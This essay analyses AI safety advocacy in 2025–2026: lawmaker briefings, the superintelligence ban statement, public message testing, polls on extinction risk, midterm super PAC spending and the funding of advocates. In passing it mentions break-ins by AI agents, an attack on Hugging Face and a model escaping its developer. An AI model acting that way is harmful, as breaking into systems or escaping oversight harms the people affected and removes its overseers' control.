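The campaign group ControlAI briefs lawmakers in the United Kingdom directly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from Superintelligence* (2025), Leticia García Martínez described meetings with members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most of the lawmakers she met knew AI mainly from occasionally using chatbots. By December 2025 more than 100 lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, and the number has since passed 125. In the campaign statement, supporters also ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

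The meetings probably caused many of the sign-ups, since most of these politicians had paid little attention to AI before. But the Commons and the Lords have about 1,400 members in total, so even if every supporter sat in Parliament, fewer than one in ten members would have signed. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are also probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation, so ControlAI may find the rest harder to persuade.

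A backbencher gives up very little by signing, and ministers decide which bills the government introduces. By the start of 2026, they still hadn't published the bill they had promised. The number of supporters shows that ControlAI can get access and win sympathy, but not that it has changed policy. ControlAI could learn more by choosing at random which lawmakers to approach first, then comparing what they and the other lawmakers say in Parliament over the following six months.

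### From a warning to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute tried again with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

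The signatories were unusually varied. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 people have now signed.

Most of these people have no special knowledge of AI, so their signatures don't help establish whether the danger is real. The signatures are more useful as political cover, because a Republican who worries about superintelligence can point to Bannon and Beck, and a Democrat can point to Rice. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who head the leading AI companies, signed the 2023 sentence on extinction and did not sign this statement, which goes beyond naming a danger and asks for a ban.

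The statement would also put the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence, since the ban would stay in place while experts disagreed. This makes sense if a mistake could be permanent. But the length of the ban would depend on what counts as "broad scientific consensus," and the statement doesn't say who would decide when scientists had reached it.

Eleven months later, Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. The statement may have made the idea seem more respectable, but the bill also followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and Sanders had been worried about AI for other reasons. The order of events doesn't show how much the signatures contributed.

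### Jobs, children or extinction?

Advocates also disagree about what to tell the public. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. This forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise all rate as very important.

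Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and existential risk came last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes.

The test shows which messages people prefer, but the least popular of the six themes might still persuade people who heard it alone. The test also didn't measure whether anyone later signed a petition or wrote to a politician. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The most popular theme may therefore be a poor way to get people to act.

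Another problem is that voters mobilised over jobs may ask for, and get, retraining schemes or limits on layoffs, neither of which would stop a model from escaping its developer. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to make AI a bigger political issue, which would make it easier to pass rules on catastrophic risks. This could work for measures that address both, such as independent testing, but advocates would still have to make the case for those that address only catastrophic risks.

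Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether existential warnings distract people from the harms AI is already causing, as critics often say. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, or described its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

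This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes the public worry less about others. It doesn't test whether existential risk takes politicians' limited staff and hearing time away from other AI issues. A legislator who cares equally about deepfakes and rogue AI might still have time for only one bill.

### Would it help to say that experts agree?

Climate campaigners have spent years telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree, partly because experiments suggested that the message works. The largest of these, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, had more than 10,000 participants. The message corrected people's underestimates of how many scientists agree and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but it did not directly increase their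 support for public action.

AI campaigners can't truthfully claim a comparable figure. They could say that thousands of researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment. That would probably alarm someone who had assumed the risk was zero, but it might reassure the many Americans who already think it is much higher. For the two most popular themes in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, appeals to consensus also did worse than plain descriptions of the risk.

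### Most people are worried

Four national polls asked Americans about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes Politico's poll of 2,064 adults. The others are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll, which is the subject of Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). They measured quite different things:

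| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 13–15 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News, published September 18 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
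| AP-NORC, published October 8 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The 73% in Quinnipiac's headline combines the "very" and "somewhat" concerned. A person who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction could reasonably be either. Politico's question better measures how likely people think the disaster is, and 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. Those people seem to be more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher. In the AP-NORC poll, someone could say "too fast" because they worry about jobs or electricity prices, without thinking about extinction.

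Like the researchers, the public worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on what other answers a poll offers. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and only 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. The public may have had the same opinion both times, because people who wanted to slow down had to pick another answer in Politico's poll.

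The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, support for the ban fell to 21%. A campaigner who quotes the 63% as support for a ban would leave out mandatory safety standards, the option most voters prefer.

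The same survey reports that 84% want Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI. But respondents were asked to agree or disagree with a statement that combined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. People also tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. Support for oversight was lower in other question formats but never fell below 59%, so a majority does seem to support some kind of rule.

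### Did the warnings change anyone's mind?

General unease about AI was high before the break-ins and seems to have changed little since. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held this view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in October. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because Pew let people answer "not sure", which 16% did. Quinnipiac found that 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was also little changed since March.

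Fear of extinction from AI in particular has grown over a longer period. Otto, of the Existential Risk Observatory, describes four surveys, each of 300 Americans, that asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto calls this a rough measure and notes that some participants didn't take the questions seriously. But the questions didn't prompt anyone to name AI, so leading wording is a less likely explanation for this rise than for most poll results.

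Concern has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Politico found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. Advocates have tried hard to keep the issue bipartisan, and most Trump voters still share the concern. But if nearly all the new worry comes from liberals, Republican politicians will feel less pressure to respond to it.

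The companies' own warnings may have helped somewhat. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and people who believe an executive's warning can trust the executive less because of it.

### Concern is not salience

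Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with others. Someone may be sincerely concerned about AI but still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

In November, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined, including immigration, health care and AI. So AI was the top issue for at most a minority of voters, probably a small one, even though nearly three quarters of adults had told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival.

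Some voters may see AI as an economic issue, for instance because they fear for their jobs. AI may also become a more important issue to voters, as 74% of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected. But voters who fear unemployment will judge politicians by different promises than voters who fear extinction.

AI affected voters most clearly through data centres. In November they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities opposed building one in their own community. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this opposition helped shape key races. People object to data centres for reasons such as electricity bills, water use and noise, none of which requires a view on superintelligence.

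Safety advocates could treat these voters as allies, since training frontier models takes enormous data centres. But if one town rejects a data centre, the developer may just build it in another. The voters may also settle for safeguards. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a local ban and a data centre with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the data centre came with safety standards and job protections.

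### Two sides with money

Both sides of the AI regulation debate spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First (not the London polling firm that ran Politico's survey), wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.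 Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The safety side lost the race despite spending nearly twice as much, but the industry side's spending did not stop a candidate who wants AI rules from winning.

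After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest effort in such a race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

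Public First had mixed results too. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group spent $600,000 against the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat. The group also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he then lost to a Democrat. It supported Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who kept his seat and talks mainly about competition with China. So a win for Public First doesn't necessarily put someone in Congress who fears extinction from AI.

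Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than AI money. The results still show that the industry couldn't easily buy the outcome it wanted. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

A super PAC can have influence without winning races if politicians fear becoming its next target. White points out that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs depend on this fear, and that their losses should weaken it. The same is probably true for AI. A Democrat who was nervous in the summer about criticising the industry has less reason to be now, though an $8 million campaign against a single state legislator is still frightening.

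### Who pays the advocates?

Critics say safety advocates have bought their influence too. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI policy staff in Washington. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and paid their salaries. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

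Critics complain that this let a small group of people put extinction on the agenda without first convincing scientists or voters that it belonged there. A member of Congress who knows little about AI will rely on whoever in the office understands it. If a donor who fears superintelligence pays that person, the donor's priorities may shape a hearing or a bill even if nobody gives instructions. Some critics add that licensing rules would have suited the leading AI companies.

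Horizon calls itself non-partisan and says its donors don't direct its fellows. Defenders also point out that outside fellowships are an old practice in Washington. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and the technology industry has many more lobbyists than the safety groups have fellows. Congress badly needs people who understand AI, and many early applicants for such jobs applied because the technology worried them.

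The money seems to have bought access but little agreement. More than two years after Politico's report, *What Washington Says About AGI* identified only 21 members of Congress who took AGI seriously, and several of those cared mainly about China. Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, as it probably would have if paid staff had been quietly running AI policy. The events that influenced politicians most in 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, didn't depend on grant funding.

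The funding is a more serious problem for the evidence about what people believe. Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the Future of Life Institute funded the survey of national security practitioners. Published methods and data let outsiders check the results, but a funder can still influence which questions researchers ask. Safety advocates should meet the disclosure standard that Casper and colleagues applied to academics with company ties.

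Safety advocates can no longer say that all the corporate money is against them, because Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, now helps pay for their side of the election fight. Safety advocates still attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October.
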